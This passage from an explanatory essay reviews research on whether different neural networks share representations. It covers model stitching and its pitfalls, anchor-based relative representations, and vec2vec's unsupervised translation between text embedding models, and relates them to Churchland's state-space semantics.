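Researchers can also transfer the description of a feature, such as "references to salt". Ognev and colleagues wrote one description for each feature in their shared list and checked it against the activations of each of their four models. These descriptions scored about as well as descriptions written for each model's own autoencoder. But the comparison covered only cases where the description had already passed a test of clarity, so it doesn't show how many descriptions transfer. They also rebuilt one model's activations from another's feature activations, which explained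 about 75% of the variance on average and beat the best affine stitch for all twelve ordered pairs of models. They could add a new model by training only its own encoder and decoder, and the old descriptions still applied. The four models come from different families, so this is broader evidence than the stitches within one family, although the training rewarded the agreement.

### A hybrid can work for the wrong reason

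When a hybrid of two networks works, researchers usually infer that the networks represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this inference can be badly wrong. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits by shape, on images with randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to sort images by background colour alone. Then they stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which colour and digit both indicated the answer. The hybrid was more accurate than the shape network by itself.

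Information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so the researchers removed the digits and gave that network only plain coloured patches. They stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, and the hybrid sorted the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried. They then dropped the colour network altogether. They made ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to produce 6,000 copies of each. Stitching these into a digit network also worked.

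They attribute these successes to clustering. If the first network's activations form ten tight groups, an affine map in a layer with many units has enough freedom to send each group to a region the second network classifies as one of its ten digits. When they increased the noise so that the groups overlapped, accuracy fell. In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself but trained the map with labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. The map learned the correspondence set by the labels, but it is hard to say that the state for 7 shares a content with the state for 8 in the same network.

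This objection applies more strongly to networks that sort images into ten classes than to language models. A language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and Chen and colleagues trained their maps to match activations rather than labels. Still, even their "simple" map from GPT-2 small to medium has nearly 800,000 weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much the map contributes, which would be a useful control.

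Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, changed the training images instead. For each ordinary image, they adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activations in the first network, even if the result looked nothing like the original to us. They trained the map on these artificial images, using the second network's own responses as the target, and tested the hybrid on ordinary images. If the networks rely on the same cues, the second network should respond to each artificial image as it does to the original, and the map will learn something useful. Otherwise, the second network's responses will be wrong, and so will the map.

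Athanasiadis and colleagues tested a network that had learned to classify photographs by a single coloured pixel whose colour indicated the class. Ordinary stitching scored its deep layers as highly similar to those of a normal network, while their new procedure put the similarity at chance. The new procedure lowered the score much less for a normal network trained from a different random start. It also found differences between ordinary image networks and networks trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to their inputs, although earlier stitching studies had found the two kinds alike. The researchers tested only image classifiers, and they note that there is no independent standard of similarity to check the scores against.

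This check is an improvement, but it also compares which inputs produce the same state in each network, so it tests a state's causes as well as its use. That seems right, because Smith and colleagues' coloured patches had all the right effects in the digit network but had nothing to do with digits.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues worked with a standard image network, which relies heavily on texture, and one trained on images with scrambled textures, which forced it to rely on shape. Stitching the standard network into the shape network worked at several layers. In the other direction, the best hybrid reached only 49% accuracy, against 76% for the standard network. The representations may be incompatible in that direction, or training may have failed to find a map that would have worked. The shape network was also worse at its own task, so its activations may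 have been less clearly grouped.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) faced a similar difficulty in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. Their networks predict how a simulated environment will change after an action, and each uses a different vision network to process images. They joined the layers of several pairs with limited loss of planning ability, but their maps were small neural networks, which have more freedom than affine maps. The model built on ResNet, an older kind of vision network, never came to resemble the others in its nearest neighbours. It also planned much worse, succeeding in 26% of trials at a pushing task where the best models reached 90%, so its different geometry may partly reflect that it had learned less.

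### Replacing the map with anchors

One way to stop a learned map from doing the work is not to learn one. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. If the anchors are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the relative representation of an input *x* is the list

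(cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₙ))

where cos is the cosine similarity of the activations for the two inputs. Suppose the anchors are pictures of a cat and a wolf. One network puts the cat at (1, 0), the wolf at (0, 1) and a dog at (3, 4). Another puts them at (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (−8, 6). The dog's similarity to the cat is 3/5 = 0.6 in the first network and 12/(10 × 2) = 0.6 in the second. Its similarity to the wolf is 4/5 = 0.8 in the first and 16/(10 × 2) = 0.8 in the second. The activations look unrelated, but the dog is (0.6, 0.8) in both.

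The lists match because the second space is the first one rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, and neither change affects angles. Stretching the space along one axis can change them. If the first network's first unit were ten times as active, the dog's list would become about (0.99, 0.13). Relative representations therefore ignore fewer differences between networks than stitching does, and they are close to Churchland's idea of a position relative to other positions.

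Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers that received only these lists, then tested them on lists from a new encoder, the part of a network that turns the input into activations. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, for deciding whether Amazon reviews are positive and for sorting questions by type.

| Task | Original encoder, with anchors | New encoder, with anchors | New encoder, without anchors |
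| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, English to Spanish | 90 | 83 | 44 |
| Reviews, English to French | 90 | 78 | 54 |
| Reviews, English to Japanese | 90 | 66 | 49 |
| Questions, different transformers | 88 | 76 | 21 |

Of these tests, this one supports Churchland most directly. The classifiers received only relative positions, yet with their original encoders they did almost as well as classifiers that received the full activations (90 against 92 on reviews). Relative position was also enough to let another encoder replace the original, though performance dropped, and dropped more for Japanese.

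Fine distinctions transferred less well than broad ones. When an image classifier for 20 broad categories received lists from a smaller transformer, its score fell from 92 to 84. With the same two encoders, the score of a classifier for 1,000 specific categories fell from 79 to 48. This fits the evidence that different networks represent broad kinds more similarly than details.

The two networks' anchors also have to correspond. For the reviews, Moschella and colleagues used English texts and their machine translations as anchors, so the translation system had already matched the languages at those points. Choosing anchors raises the Nebraska problem again, because the geometry doesn't determine which places to compare Nebraska with.

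### Matching with no pairs at all

Every method so far, including Laakso and Cottrell's, requires knowing which input produced which point in each network. This leaves open whether the points could be matched from their geometry alone.

Machine translation researchers had a reason to think one network could use another's representations. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) explains that if two languages' word spaces had exactly the same shape, their tables of similarities between words would be identical except for the order of the rows and columns. Finding the right order would then give a dictionary. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) aligned word spaces on a similar principle to build bilingual dictionaries, including English-Russian and English-Chinese ones.

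Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the approach to whole passages of text. They worked with embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector and are widely used in search. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two models, made from different passages, so no passage appears on both sides. It passes both sets through a common space and trains the translation to meet four demands:

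- Auxiliary networks try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translation has to defeat them.
- A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own space should return unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model's space and back.
- The similarities between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

To test the method, they translated 8,192 new vectors at a time and checked how often the nearest genuine vector in the target space came from the same passage. A random guess would be right 1 time in 8,192. They trained only on Wikipedia-based passages but also tested on 800 tweets and 8,192 medical records.

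| Models | Passages like those in training | Tweets | Medical records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built on different base networks | 82% to 100% | 53% to 100% | 1% to 60% |
| Built on the same base network | 99% to 100% | 91% to 100% | 46% to 100% |

Models that share a base network are not a real test of translation, because their vectors already matched at least 99% of the time without it on passages like those used in training. The impressive results are for models with different base networks, whose untranslated vectors almost never matched. Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine between a translation and its target, but accuracy is a better guide here. For one pair, vec2vec's average cosine was 0.87, while a baseline that matched almost nothing correctly had 0.85.

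vec2vec's results bear on the problem of which corner is red. If real embedding spaces were as symmetrical as the four-colour rectangle, vec2vec would often have settled on a wrong match that fitted as well as the right one. Its success suggests that these spaces are irregular enough for geometry to determine most of the match between two models, without anyone identifying points by their causes. This gives a defender of Churchland better evidence than any similarity score does.

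Finding the match from geometry was still difficult. Jha and colleagues also tried pairing points by comparing the distances within each set. Both sets came from the same 8,192 passages, which gave this method an advantage, but it found almost no correct pairs between models with different base networks. In one direction between two models, vec2vec's accuracy was 92% with a million vectors from each model, 81% with only 50,000 from the first, and 1% with 10,000 from the first. Removing any one of several parts of vec2vec, including the requirement about similarities, also reduced accuracy to about zero. Because training was unstable, they ran it from several random starts and kept the best result.

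Jha and colleagues also tested whether the target model's tools worked on the translated vectors. For medical records, they listed the ten disease descriptions nearest to each translated vector. Between models with different base networks, the list included a correct description for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% or more for vectors that needed no translation. They take the method's success with concepts such as "alveolar periostitis", which never appeared in its training data, as evidence of a universal representation. But given the low figures, the translation seems to work well for ordinary subjects and much less well for specialised ones. Accuracy for CLIP, a model trained partly on images, ranged from 0% to 72%.

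The models in these experiments were not independent, because they had learned from human writing, mostly in English, and had been trained toward similar goals. Jha and colleagues state their hypothesis only for models with the same objective and kind of input. A match also shows which points in two spaces correspond, but not whether those points are about dogs.

The two samples of passages also came from the same collection, so they had roughly the same mix of subjects. The method can benefit from that, because it adjusts one cloud of vectors to coincide as closely as possible with the other. If half of one sample were about cricket and half of the other about football, the easiest way to match the clouds might be to translate cricket into football. Two people's experience can also differ in this way. Testing the method on one sample from a vet's reading and another from a dog-walker's would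 show how much of the match comes from the shape of the space and how much from the samples covering the same subjects equally often.
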